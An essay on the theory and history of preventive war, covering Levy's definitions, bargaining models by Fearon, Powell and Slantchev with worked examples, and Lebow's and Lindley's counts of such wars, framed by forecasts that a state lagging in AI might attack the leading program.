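# How Often Declining States Start Preventive Wars, and What the Record Says About Attacks on a Leading AI Program

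## What preventive war is and why theory expects it

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to grow weaker relative to a rival and would rather fight now than later. The political scientist Jack Levy notes in *Preventive War* (2011) that historians have found this reasoning behind decisions for war across nearly three millennia. It is also central to several theories of how great powers behave. Some forecasters now use it to predict that a state falling behind in artificial intelligence will attack the leader's program before the gap grows too wide. How credible these forecasts are depends on how often declining states have actually fought for this reason, and on why theorists thought they would.

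### A working definition

Levy treats preventive war as a strategy in which a state uses military force to forestall a shift in power toward a rival. He calls a whole war preventive when this motive was its primary cause. Because the decline is relative, a state that is growing stronger can still have the motive if its rival is growing faster, as Levy pointed out earlier in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). The rival doesn't have to be on course to overtake it, since a state that will remain the stronger of the two may still lose bargaining leverage it cares about. The motive depends on the shift leaders expect, whether or not it would have happened.

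Levy deliberately keeps the definition narrow. A declining state can also look for allies, build up its arms, revive its economy or act covertly against its rival, but he does not count these as preventive war even though they have the same aim. Other scholars define the term more broadly. Levy is also somewhat uneasy with the label because most wars have several causes, and he can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own.

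Preemption is something else, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A state preempts when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and it wants the advantage of striking first. Levy's example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in 1967. Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was preventive: the aim was to stop Iraq from acquiring a capability that would have mattered years later. (Because Israel hit one facility and did not go to war with Iraq, the usual name for this is a preventive strike.)

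Leaders who preempt would mostly prefer no war but think one is coming anyway, while leaders with a preventive motive want the war, at least in the short term, and won't give it up for a modest concession. Who shoots first is therefore a poor guide to motive. Levy adopts the view that in the July crisis of 1914, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first so that it would take the blame.

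### "Better now than later"

A declining state considering preventive war weighs fighting now against a future in which its rival is stronger. In that future it will have less leverage, face growing demands, and fight on worse terms if war comes. Both choices are risky, and Levy lists the conditions under which war should look like the better gamble.

The first factor is the size of the expected shift. A larger future advantage lets the rival extract larger concessions, so Levy expects complete power transitions, in which the rising state overtakes the declining one, to be more likely to lead to war than smaller shifts. A smaller shift is most dangerous when it takes the rival across a military threshold, and the clearest case is acquiring nuclear weapons.

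The speed of a rival's rise matters because leaders rarely know how far the rise will go, and they take a fast one as a sign that it will go a long way. A fast rise also leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. Permanence matters because a state doesn't need to fight over a disadvantage that will pass. In the mid-1930s British leaders expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers that expectation the critical factor in their choice of appeasement.

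The incentive to attack also depends on what the rival is likely to do with its strength. An old rivalry or an unresolved territorial dispute makes it more plausible that the rival will exploit its position, and some leaders come to see war as unavoidable. The German chief of staff Moltke said in 1912, "I believe a war to be unavoidable and: the sooner the better." Leaders who expect war can also lack alternatives to attacking. When Egypt bought arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955, Israeli leaders already believed that a second round of war with Egypt was inevitable, and they had failed to get arms of their own from France or the United States. Getting those arms would have weakened the case for attacking.

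Alliances are the most obvious alternative to preventive war, but in his 1987 article Levy doubted that great powers would rely on them for long. Allies change their minds, often for domestic reasons, and an alliance does not remove the source of the threat. Internal renewal, such as an industrial policy to reverse the decline, works slowly, so it suits states that do not face an immediate military threat.

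Finally, the declining state must have a good chance of winning now with tolerable losses. This is why weak states seldom attack stronger rivals whose lead is growing, though Japan in 1941 is an important exception. A greater military advantage does not always make an attack more likely, because a state that is far stronger than a small but growing opponent faces no near threat to its position and has little reason to hurry. Leaders considering a limited strike must also judge whether it would destroy the capability and how soon the target could rebuild it. If rebuilding would take only a few years, the gain may be too brief to justify the risk.

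The strategist Bernard Brodie thought it unlike politicians to risk everything now for a speculative gain in the distant future, especially since they can leave their successors to deal with the consequences of waiting. Levy counters with some evidence from psychology that people take larger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. A leader who sees only decline ahead may therefore be more willing to gamble than Brodie thought.

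Levy himself describes these as mostly separate hypotheses about pairs of variables, not a worked-out theory, although Dale Copeland has tried to build one. The list is a good guide to what to look for in a given case, but it is a weak basis for prediction because the conditions aren't weighted and almost any crisis will meet some of them and not others.

### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

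The argument so far also doesn't explain why the two states fail to make a deal. Even if the declining state would rather fight now than be forced into concessions later, war would harm the rising state too, and both would be better off with a deal.

Game theorists start from the observation that two states in a dispute can both do better by settling than by fighting. Suppose the dispute is over something worth 1 in total, the stronger state would win a war with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.7 to the stronger state and 0.1 to the weaker, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger state more than 0.7 and less than 0.9. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) showed that such settlements exist under very broad conditions. If the balance of power changes, the terms change too, but a settlement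 that both sides prefer to war still exists. Lake and Wan (2025), in an essay for IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, write that power affects who gains more in a settlement "but not the probability of war". Taken alone, this would mean that a declining state loses some of its share but has no reason to fight.

Fearon found two main ways in which rational states could still end up at war. One is private information. Each side knows more than the other about its own strength and resolve, and has reasons to bluff or conceal what it knows, so they may fail to find a deal they both prefer to war. The other is a commitment problem. Both sides can see such a deal, but at least one will have an incentive to break it later, and there is no world government to enforce it. Fearon classified preventive war as a commitment problem. It can occur even when the two states fully agree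 about their relative power and understand each other's aims.

Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), argued that research had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the standard private-information models, a state that knew exactly what its adversary wanted would always prefer to concede it. Powell thought this gave an odd picture of 1939. Britain became more certain about what kind of adversary Hitler was after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, but this brought war closer because British leaders concluded that they were unwilling to satisfy him. Powell proposed that such cases result from a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. He found the same mechanism in preventive wars, preemptive attacks and disputes over strategically valuable territory, so prevention and preemption share a bargaining problem even though their motives differ.

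### A model with two periods

Branislav Slantchev's *Rationalist Theories of War* (2014) illustrates the mechanism with a small model. A declining state and a rising state must divide a stake worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. In either period they can agree on a division or fight, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. The declining state would win a war today with probability pH (H for high) and a war tomorrow with the lower probability pL. War costs the declining state cA and the rising state cB, measured in the same units as the stake.

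If the declining state fights today, it wins both stakes with probability pH and bears the costs of war, cA, whether it wins or loses. War is therefore worth 2pH − cA to it.

Peace is worth what it gets today plus what it gets tomorrow. Today the rising state can hand over the whole stake at most, which is 1. Tomorrow it will concede no more than pL + cB. A war tomorrow would be worth (1 − pL) − cB to the rising state, and a concession of pL + cB leaves it with exactly that amount, so it would sooner fight than give up more. The best peace that the declining state can count on is worth 1 + pL + cB. It prefers war if 2pH − cA is larger than this, which after rearranging becomes:

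2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1

The term 2pH is the value of fighting while strong, before costs. The model subtracts pL because the declining state would keep that much bargaining power tomorrow without a war. It also subtracts the declining state's own cost of fighting, cA. The rising state's cost, cB, counts against war too, because the rising state will concede up to cB tomorrow to avoid a fight, which makes peace more attractive to the declining state today. The 1 on the right is the most anyone can hand over today. Writing 2pH − pL as pH + (pH − pL) shows the size of the shift in power, pH − pL. Without a shift, the left side cannot exceed 1, because pH is a probability, so there is no war.

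Three cases show how the terms work against each other.

| Chance of winning today (pH) | Chance of winning tomorrow (pL) | Cost of war to each side | 2pH − pL − (cA + cB) | Value of war to the declining state | Best credible peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | Peace |

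When the declining state's chances of winning fall from 0.8 to 0.3 and the losses from fighting are small, it attacks. Both sides end up worse off than they could have been. The war leaves the declining state with 1.5 and the rising state with 0.3 on average, whereas a division of 0.8 to 0.2 in both periods would have given them 1.6 and 0.4. The rising state would gladly sign a treaty on those terms in the first period. But in the second, the treaty would give it 0.2 when it could expect 0.6 from a war, and nobody could force it to keep its promise. Even if the rising state sincerely intends to keep the treaty when it signs, both sides can work out what it will want to do once it is stronger.

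The rising state cannot solve the problem by conceding more in advance, either. The declining state would need 1.1 today to stay at peace, and the rising state would be willing to give up as much as 1.3 to be left alone while it grows, but today's entire stake is only 1.

With a milder decline, to 0.5, the declining state needs only 0.9 of today's stake to stay at peace, which the rising state can give. With the original decline and war losses of 0.3 on each side, it needs only 0.7. Larger losses from fighting can therefore make peace possible despite the same fall in power.

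### Fear of the later peace

In this model, if the declining state in the top row of the table does not attack today, the two sides will reach a settlement tomorrow without fighting. That settlement would give the declining state 0.4 at best, so the state attacks today to avoid it. Fearon stressed that this differs from the usual account, because the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" and need not fear being attacked. His example is the American-led war over Kuwait in 1991. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard with a country that depended on that oil.

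Slantchev observes that if the declining state is worried about the terms of peace, it doesn't matter whether the rising state ever intends to attack. Denying that intention, a common reply to arguments for preventive war, therefore doesn't address this worry. Levy lists both fears, a weaker bargaining position and a worse war later. They are hard to separate in practice, because a state's future leverage depends on what would happen if the two states fought.

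The declining state has a commitment problem too. It cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept harsher terms, because by then giving way will be less harmful than fighting. If it could, the rising state would gain nothing in bargaining from its new strength, and there would be no reason for war now.

The model assumes one of Levy's conditions without argument, namely that the rising state will press for everything its new strength allows. This is probably fair between bitter rivals. But if the two states have few quarrels, or if a hard bargain would put at risk things the rising state cares about, the later peace may be quite bearable for the declining state, and the inequality then overstates the danger.

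### How much war the theory predicts

The table's assumptions also favor peace, because the declining state gets the best terms that the rising state could credibly offer tomorrow. In Fearon's original version, the rising state sets the terms and concedes only enough to keep the declining state from fighting, which is pL − cA in the two-period model. If the declining state expects that amount instead, it attacks in all three cases.

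Fearon's own model runs over an unlimited number of periods and predicts war even more readily. War follows if δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)². Here p1 and p2 are the *rising* state's chances of winning before and after the shift, cB is now the declining state's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much states value the next period compared with this one. For patient states, δ is close to 1, so the right side is close to 0. With δ at 0.9, an increase in the rising state's chances from 0.2 to 0.3 is enough to cause war, even if war would cost the declining state half of everything at stake over all periods.

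In a similar model, Powell found that peace is much easier to sustain. The declining state makes the offers, and war destroys a fraction d of what the two states are fighting over. If the states are patient enough, war follows when the shift in the probability of winning, multiplied by (1 − d), exceeds d. If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, it follows only when the shift exceeds 0.25. A war that would destroy half the stake is never worth starting, because the shift would have to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability.

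The two results differ so much largely because they make different assumptions about who sets the terms after the shift, which observers can rarely know in advance. Whether bargaining theory predicts preventive war therefore depends on those assumptions. Under Fearon's, patient states should fight over quite modest declines, while under Powell's they should fight only over big ones, and only when war would do fairly little damage.

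Powell's version also shows why the speed of a shift matters apart from its size. His general condition compares the shift in each period with what the two sides save by not fighting. If the declining state loses 0.5 in one step, the shift is well above the threshold of 0.25. If it loses the same amount in five steps of 0.1, no step reaches the threshold, and the rising state can compensate the declining state at each stage.

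### The motive is common and the war is not

States grow at uneven rates, so at almost any time some state is losing ground to another and has at least a weak motive for preventive war. A strict reading of power politics implies that a declining leader should attack its challenger, but power shifts "have only sometimes resulted in war", as Randall Schweller wrote in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992). Britain did not fight the United States when the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union, or later China, to stop them from building nuclear weapons.

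By contrast, the historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, and Fearon quoted him to show how common such motives are. The two observations are compatible because Taylor began with wars and asked what had moved the leaders who started them. Even if he was right about every war, his claim leaves open how many declining states in those decades had the motive and kept the peace. Forecasting what a declining state will do requires that number.

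The bargaining models allow for peace during a power shift if the shift is small or slow enough, or if war would be destructive enough. But if the motive for preventive war is as widespread as uneven growth suggests, then either most shifts met one of these conditions or something the models leave out has held declining states back.

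## Why bargaining models predict more war than occurs

Motives for preventive war are common but the wars are rare, which suggests that the bargaining models may predict too much war. Defenders can reply that the models identify a condition for war but don't predict how often states meet it. The theory fails only if many states met the condition and stayed at peace.

### How fast power shifts in practice

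The two-period example shows how demanding the condition is. A state that would win a war today with probability 0.8, when war would cost each side 0.1, attacks only if it expects its chances to fall below 0.4. Economic growth rarely shifts power that quickly. Suppose, crudely, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of the two states' combined resources. If the rising state's resources grow 3 percent a year faster than its rival's, the declining state's chances take about 75 years to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. Even with a gap of 7 percent, the fall would take 33 years. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) calls large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare".

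This defense holds only if slow decline does not lead to war. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) modeled shifts in power that can continue over any number of periods, and found that a relatively slow shift can also cause war if it persists.

Powell's condition, which compares each period with the next, shows how this can happen. It guarantees war when a single step is large enough, but it doesn't guarantee peace when every step is small. In his version of the model, war would destroy a fifth of the stake. If the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in five steps of 0.1, fighting today is worth 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64 of the stake, to that state. After the last step, the rising state could get 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56, by fighting, so the declining state can keep at most 0.44 in each later period. Before then, it can keep at most the whole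 stake.

If the states value each period 95 percent as much as the one before, the five periods of the shift make up about 23 percent of the total value. The best possible peace is worth 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.44, or about 0.57. That is less than 0.64, so peace cannot last through all five steps, even though no single step is big enough to cause a war on its own. If they value each period only 90 percent as much, the same sum gives 0.67, and the rising state can compensate its rival throughout the shift.

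Krainin's result extends the theory to more cases, though perhaps not to ordinary growth. In this version, a decline from 0.8 to 0.3 over 75 years causes war only if the states discount the future by less than about 0.6 percent a year, which would require very patient governments.

Krainin also found that the war may come only after a delay. This complicates counting cases, because a state that has declined peacefully for twenty years might be showing restraint or might not have reached the point of attacking yet.

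### Bargaining over power itself

The standard models let two states divide a prize but take their future strength as given. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state doesn't give up some of that strength. In his model, the states also divide a stock of military resources, and each side's share determines its chance of winning in the next period. The declining state can't rely on the rising state's promise to behave well once strong, but giving up arms now limits what the rising state can do later, because it can't use ships it has scrapped.

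To satisfy the declining state in the two-period example, the rising state would have to hand over all of today's stake and disarm enough to raise its rival's chance of winning tomorrow from 0.3 to 0.4. The rising state would still end up with 0.5, more than the 0.3 it could expect from a war today. Chadefaux proves that when states can make such trades freely, war never occurs, however large or rapid the shift. A power shift between two states is therefore not enough to explain war.

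Plenty of states have bargained this way. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul held his navy to two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. When Russian victories over Turkey in 1769 alarmed Austria, the partition of Poland gave Austria territory to make up for its relative loss. The United States announced it would build a navy "second to none" before agreeing to limits in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In 1951 France and Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which would give each early warning if the other began to rearm.

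These cases show that states bargain over power, but they are weaker evidence that the bargains prevented wars. Chadefaux quotes officials of the 1920s who thought a war between Britain and the United States was possible, but it's far from clear that Britain would have started one if the Washington conference had failed.

Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) also argue in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* that a settlement can hold through shifts that older models treat as dangerous. In their model, a "grand bargain" follows a period in which one state arms step by step and wins repeated concessions. They apply it to the end of the Great Game, the rivalry between Britain and Russia in Central Asia, during which British elites seriously considered war.

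Bargains over power can also fail, and Chadefaux spends much of his article on how. Some capabilities don't come in small units. A state with its first nuclear weapon cannot give up a tenth of it, so any concession may be too small to reassure its rival or so large that it puts the state itself in danger. Third parties raise the price, because a state that disarms to satisfy one rival also weakens itself against the others. (They can restrain the declining state too. Levy points out that attacking a rising power may leave the attacker weaker against everyone else, which matters more when there are several great powers.)

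Limits on economic growth are harder to negotiate than limits on ships. In Chadefaux's example, China might not be willing to grow more slowly just to reassure its neighbors. Rivals also often fear several things at once. Levy notes that in 1904 Japan was worried about the Trans-Siberian railway, Russia's growing Far Eastern fleet and the fortification of Port Arthur. A naval treaty would have dealt with only one of these concerns.

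Domestic opposition can also obstruct agreements. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister Hamaguchi signed a further naval agreement, which the army and many right-wing politicians regarded as treason, and someone later tried to assassinate him. Even if a government overcomes such opposition, its successor may abandon the agreement, so a change of leadership can bring back the commitment problem.

### Arms programs a rival can see

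Slow economic growth may explain why most decline is peaceful, but states can also change the balance of power quickly by arming. Monteiro and Alexandre Debs argue in *Known Unknowns*, which Monteiro summarizes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, that most large and rapid shifts come from military investment. Such shifts are endogenous, meaning that a state decides whether to cause one and can consider how its rival will react.

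If the rival can see everything, the two states stay at peace. A weapons program takes time to change the balance of power, so a rival that would rather fight than live with the result can attack before the weapons are ready. The state considering the program knows this and doesn't start it, so the balance doesn't shift and neither side has a reason to fight.

When states can arm in secret, a rival may attack on suspicion, because if it always waited for proof, they would be tempted to hide a weapon until it was finished. In the two-period model, a little suspicion can be enough. Suppose a strong state is certain to win a war today, but each side would lose 0.05 by fighting. If its weak opponent has no secret program, peace gives the strong state the whole stake in both periods, worth 2. If there is a program that would cut the strong state's chances of winning to 0.5, peace is worth 1.55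 at best. War today is worth 1.95 in either case, so the strong state does better by attacking if it thinks the chance of a program is above one in nine. If it judges the odds correctly and attacks at that threshold, eight in nine of its targets will turn out not to have been arming.

Doubling the strong state's cost of war would raise the threshold to two in nine. This fits one of the article's odder findings, that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that aren't arming. Monteiro and Debs illustrate the argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

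On this account, preventive wars are rare partly because the threat of them works as a deterrent. It is harder for the argument to explain why rivals left alone nuclear programs they knew about. It can do so if the rivals thought that even a timely attack would do them more harm than good, but in those cases the threat of attack failed to deter the states building the programs.

### Doubt about whether a shift is coming

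Uncertainty makes war possible in Monteiro and Debs's model, but in other models it can keep the peace. Dong (2023) looks at states that stall negotiations while they build arms or look for allies. An opponent would prefer to attack if the delay is deliberate but not if it is unavoidable, and it can't be sure which is the case. A rising state can therefore pass off stalling as ordinary delay until the shift in power is complete. This works only for a while, because the longer the talks go on, the more the opponent suspects that the delay is deliberate.

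Bas and Schub, in *Peaceful Uncertainty* (2017), question a more basic assumption, that states know how power is about to shift. In their model, states estimate the shift from their own and their adversary's past and present capabilities, and keep updating the estimate. Earlier models treat a sudden shock in one state's favor as a window of opportunity that the state knows will close. A state that isn't sure its advantage will disappear has less reason to attack at once. Bas and Schub conclude that commitment problems can still cause war, but that models without this uncertainty predict too much of it.

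In the two-period example, a state that is certain its chances of winning will fall from 0.8 to 0.3 goes to war. If it thinks its chances might instead stay at 0.8, it attacks only when it puts the probability of the fall above 80 percent. In this simple version, doubt makes war less likely only because it makes the expected fall smaller. If the forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, doubt would not change the state's decision.

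Schub later made a similar argument about leaders, according to a report by the American public radio organization PRI (2021). A state has some reason to tolerate a rival's current leader when that leader is about to be replaced and little is known about the successor. The next leader may be less aggressive. If not, the weapons the state has bought in the meantime will still be useful in a later war.

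These results can be reconciled because the effect of uncertainty depends on what leaders would have believed without it. Doubt makes war less attractive when everyone would otherwise have expected a shift in power, and more attractive when a state would otherwise have ruled out a rival's program. Uncertainty alone could therefore support a forecast of either more war or less.

All of these models also assume that leaders can assign probabilities to what they don't know. Jonathan Kirshner, a political scientist critical of the bargaining approach, objects that war is too uncertain for this, and that sensible people with the same information can disagree about how a war would go. Levy similarly argues that how leaders weigh the risks of preventive war against those of waiting often depends on their personalities and views of the world, which are hard to measure even in a single historical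 case. If they are right, no leader could have worked out a threshold of 80 percent. That would not necessarily mean less war, because a leader who can't estimate the odds may wait and see or may panic.

### Leaders with short horizons

The discussion so far has treated the declining state as a single actor that cares as much about the future as about the present. Bernard Brodie described politicians who care less about the future because they can leave the consequences of waiting to their successors.

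The two-period model can take this into account by giving the second period a weight of w, where w = 1 means that it counts as much as the first. War is then worth pH(1 + w) − cA to the declining state and the best credible peace is worth 1 + w(pL + cB), so the state attacks if:

pH(1 + w) − w·pL − (cA + w·cB) > 1

With pH at 0.8, pL at 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, w = 1 gives 1.1 and war, as before. If the leader counts the second period at half weight, the left side falls to 0.9 and there is peace. (A simpler version that leaves both costs unweighted, pH(1 + w) − w·pL − (cA + cB), gives 0.85 and the same answer.)

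The switch comes at w = 0.75. If the two periods are ten years apart, a leader who discounts the future by about 3 percent a year is at that point. That modest rate is enough to prevent a war that the original model treats as certain, without any change in military power.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that caring about the future makes these conflicts worse. Tingley (2011) had people play a bargaining game, based on Fearon's model, in which the players' strength changed, and found that a higher chance of further rounds led to more inefficient outcomes. Scholars of international politics more often expect repeated dealings to help two sides cooperate.

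A short time horizon in the rising state, by contrast, makes war more likely. Chadefaux found that when states bargain over something that also affects their future power, such as territory, a rising state that cares little about the future won't make large concessions now to secure it. A patient declining state may then fight. The safest pair would be a declining state with a short horizon and a rising state with a long one.

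Impatience may not explain why fewer wars occur than the bargaining model predicts, because people don't seem to treat all future outcomes alike. Streich and Levy (2007), in *Time Horizons, Discounting, and Intertemporal Choice*, observed that political scientists had mostly borrowed the standard model from economics, in which each further year of delay reduces a payoff by the same percentage, and described how actual choices depart from it. Levy cites this work for evidence that people discount future gains more than future losses. A leader who would give a future gain half weight might give a future loss a weight of 0.8. Decline is a loss, and at w = 0.8 the left side of the inequality comes to 1.02, so the bargaining model again predicts war.

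The willingness to gamble to avoid a loss, which Levy contrasted with Brodie's view, works in the same direction. Levy adds that leaders in a crisis often conclude that all their options are bad. The inequality leaves out this willingness to gamble because it compares average outcomes, regardless of how people feel about risk.

Short horizons don't reliably make leaders cautious, either. *The Politics of Diversion* studies how the risk of losing office affects decisions to use force, and finds that leaders with short horizons behave more aggressively. This fits the idea that a leader in trouble at home may pick a fight abroad to rally support. The study covers the use of force in general, so it doesn't show that Brodie was wrong about preventive war, but it makes it risky to assume that a politician worried about the next few months will be peaceful.

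### Taxes and loans

Governments also have to fund the military buildups that shift power. In *The domestic politics of strategic retrenchment, power shifts, and preventive war*, Chapman, Moser and McDonald (2015) model two states, one of which has to negotiate with a domestic opposition over taxes for the military. A divided country may be unable to arm as fast as its economy would allow, so an expected power shift may not happen. But they also find that fiscal relief that saves a government from revolution can free money for arms and upset the international order.

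Borrowing can increase how much the rising state hands over today. In the original example, the declining state needed 1.1 to stay at peace, but today's stake was only 1. If the rising state could borrow the missing 0.1 and repay it from its larger share tomorrow, both sides would avoid the war. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a bond market to the standard bargaining model. In that model, higher interest on government debt makes war more likely because it makes compensation more expensive.

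The most dangerous shifts in that model are extreme but fairly improbable, plausibly because lenders are wary of a state that can repay them only if it rises as far as it hopes. This is in tension with the reassuring view of uncertainty in *Peaceful Uncertainty*. A small chance of a very large shift may not frighten a rival into attacking today, but it may make it harder for the rising state to borrow enough to buy the rival off.

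### Which amendments can be tested

Researchers can test an amendment if they can measure what it depends on before they know whether there was a war. Expected power is the most promising candidate. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to estimate how strong each state should have expected the other to become. As a state's expected future chance of winning rose, the other state became more likely to start a war against it. Bas and Schub report that tests on power shifts and interstate wars also support their model. Dong's dissertation, *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, measures how uncertain states were at the time about future military power. All of this work relies on researchers' reconstructions of what leaders should have expected, which may differ from what they did expect.

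Researchers can also observe interest rates, so they can test the claim about debt in much the same way. The argument about hidden arms programs is only partly testable. If it is correct, attacks should mostly follow doubtful intelligence about a program, which historians can check. It also implies that many states never started a program because they feared an attack, but those decisions may have left few archival records.

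Chadefaux's account is harder to test. He argues that states often hold back from arming without any negotiation, so counting treaties understates how much bargaining over power takes place. This is plausible, but it means that both a treaty and the absence of an arms race can count in favor of the theory. If war does break out, a defender can say that bargaining over power was impossible or would have meant giving up too much. Testing the account would require deciding beforehand which obstacles count and how serious they must be. One of Chadefaux's results also depends on discount rates, which he concedes are not readily observable.

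For the same reason, leaders' time horizons and loss aversion mostly explain the record after the fact. A researcher who knows the outcome can easily say that leaders waited because they were short-sighted or attacked because they were desperate. Proxies for time horizons, such as a leader's risk of losing office, can be measured in advance, and Brodie's argument would make a real prediction if researchers applied them to declining states in particular. Whether leaders see their situation as a loss is harder to establish without reading their papers, which researchers can usually do only once the outcome is known.

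## Defining and counting preventive wars

Counts of preventive wars range from none in modern history, under a strict enough definition, to up to a third of all major wars since 1816, under a loose one that also includes preemptive wars. Much of this range comes from choices that researchers make before they look at any war, though historians also disagree about the cases.

### A motive or a type of war

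Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive, which can be one of several behind a decision, rather than of preventive wars. He objects that the term "preventive war" combines a cause and its effect in one concept, so anyone who uses it has to say how much the motive must have mattered. If the motive must have been sufficient on its own, Levy thinks no war would qualify. If it only has to have been necessary, the term can still mislead by singling out one necessary condition among several. Fear of Egypt's new Czech arms may have been necessary for Israel's attack in 1956, but so were other conditions. A researcher could therefore report three totals for the same period: wars in which the motive was present, wars that would not have happened without it, and wars in which it was the main cause, as Levy's own definition requires.

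Other scholars define prevention more broadly. Jonathan Renshon defines it as action to "forestall a grave national security threat", and the threat can be a loss of status or prestige as well as power. The historian Paul Schroeder accepts the logic of fighting now rather than later but also counts wars in which leaders mainly feared a breakdown of international order and fought to restore it. Michael Doyle and others who write about "anticipatory self-defense" also use a broader definition. Levy objects that these definitions group too many different causes together.

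The First World War shows how much the choice of definition matters. In Levy's account, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but feared that by 1917 they might lose to Russia and France together. If that fear was the main cause, the war was preventive under any definition. But the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War* (2010), thinks that Germany and Austria-Hungary fought primarily for standing, or rank and honor among states. The Kaiser saw the crisis as a duel in which he acted as second to the Austrian emperor. If Lebow is right, the war does not fit Levy's definition, but it still fits Renshon's, provided that leaders were trying to prevent a further loss of prestige.

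### Lebow's count of motives

Lebow's view of 1914 is part of a larger study of 94 interstate wars since 1648, each of which caused more than 1,000 combat deaths and involved at least one great, dominant or rising power. He used histories, and sometimes primary sources, to judge who started each war and why. He sorted the motives into security, material interest, standing, revenge and a residual category, and counted 107 motives because some wars had more than one. Standing accounts for 62 of them (58 percent) and security for 19 (18 percent). Revenge, material interest and the residual category account for the other 26.

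Security was a motive in about 20 percent of the wars Lebow counted. That figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of preventive wars than an estimate of it, because Lebow deliberately defined security broadly to be fair to theories he disagrees with. His definition covers preemption, attacks on third parties to help win another war, and any war to preserve territory, independence or a regime. It includes the wars of the early coalitions against revolutionary France and the Soviet invasion of Hungary.

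The figure is an upper limit only if Lebow has identified the motives correctly, and his method can hide preventive reasoning. He lists 107 motives for 94 wars, so at least 81 of the wars have only one motive. Fear of decline often explains when a war starts better than why it is fought. A ruler may want a war for glory but start it this year because the enemy will have finished its fortresses by next year. If "standing" is the only motive listed for that war, the count misses the preventive reason for its timing.

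The motive assigned to a war also depends on how far back a researcher looks. Lebow attributes Japan's attack in 1941 to security because Japanese leaders, facing an oil embargo, thought they had to fight before it became impossible. He adds that there would have been no embargo if Japan had not invaded China in pursuit of hegemony. A researcher who started a few years earlier, with that invasion, could classify the same war as one about standing. Lebow put Hitler's wars against Western Europe, the Balkans and Russia in the residual category because he thinks they defy rational explanation, although some realists have explained them by Germany's strategic interests.

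In Lebow's defense, he says he favored other motives over standing wherever he could, and he gave security equal weight for 1914 against his own judgment. Changing a few entries also wouldn't close the gap between 62 for standing and 19 for security. The data are good evidence that fear for security was seldom the only reason to start a war, but much weaker evidence of how often it was one of the deciding reasons.

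Lebow uses "rising power" to mean a state still seeking recognition as a great power. That excludes Russia in 1914, which had been a great power for almost two centuries. His finding that none of the 21 wars he attributes to dominant powers was against a rising power is therefore weaker evidence about preventive war than it seems. His "declining powers" are states such as the Ottoman Empire and eighteenth-century Spain, and he classes Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as great powers. A search of his data for wars by declining powers would miss these two states, the ones most often said to have fought because they feared decline.

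### Counting from existing databases

Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, tried to avoid judging motives case by case. For 79 major wars from 1816 to 1997, he used databases that record which states wanted to overturn the status quo and which side attacked. When a state content with the status quo attacked one that was not, he assumed that fear drove the attack. He counted 15 wars, or 19 percent, as preemptive or preventive, but could not separate the two because the databases don't show how imminent the threat was. Adding 11 wars in which both sides or neither wanted change raises the total to 26, or 33 percent.

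Lindley's best estimate is 23 wars, or 29 percent, which he reached by comparing the attackers' strength. In the 15 clearer cases, the attacker had on average 45 percent of the two sides' combined capabilities, against 70 percent for states that attacked to change the status quo. The attackers in the 11 doubtful cases were closer in strength to the first group, so he added eight of those cases. He assumes that frightened states attack from weakness because they cannot choose when to fight. This may be true of preemption, but it fits badly with the standard account of preventive war, in which a state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

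The count also depends on how the initiator is defined. In one database, the initiator is the side that made the first attack in strength, while in another it is the side that took the first military action of any kind, including a threat. The two differ on 22 of the 79 wars. Only nine wars in Lindley's appendix are on both lists, though he thinks the choice of rule matters little because the first gives 15 clear cases and the second gives 17. Israel's attacks in 1956 and 1967 and Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 count under the first rule but not the second. The Second World War counts only under the second, because Poland appears as its initiator. The First World War is on neither list. The Vietnam War is on both, although Lindley concedes that many analysts would hesitate to include it.

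Reading the cases one by one gives a much smaller count of preemptive wars. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. Only the Six-Day War is among Lindley's 15. The essay calls preventive wars "common", but its test is very generous. It requires only that the attackers believed they were acting preventively, which most states that attack without immediate provocation can claim. Reiter's test is narrower because it requires a belief that the enemy is about to strike, which historians can check in documents covering a few weeks. Fear of a distant future is much easier to claim and harder to disprove.

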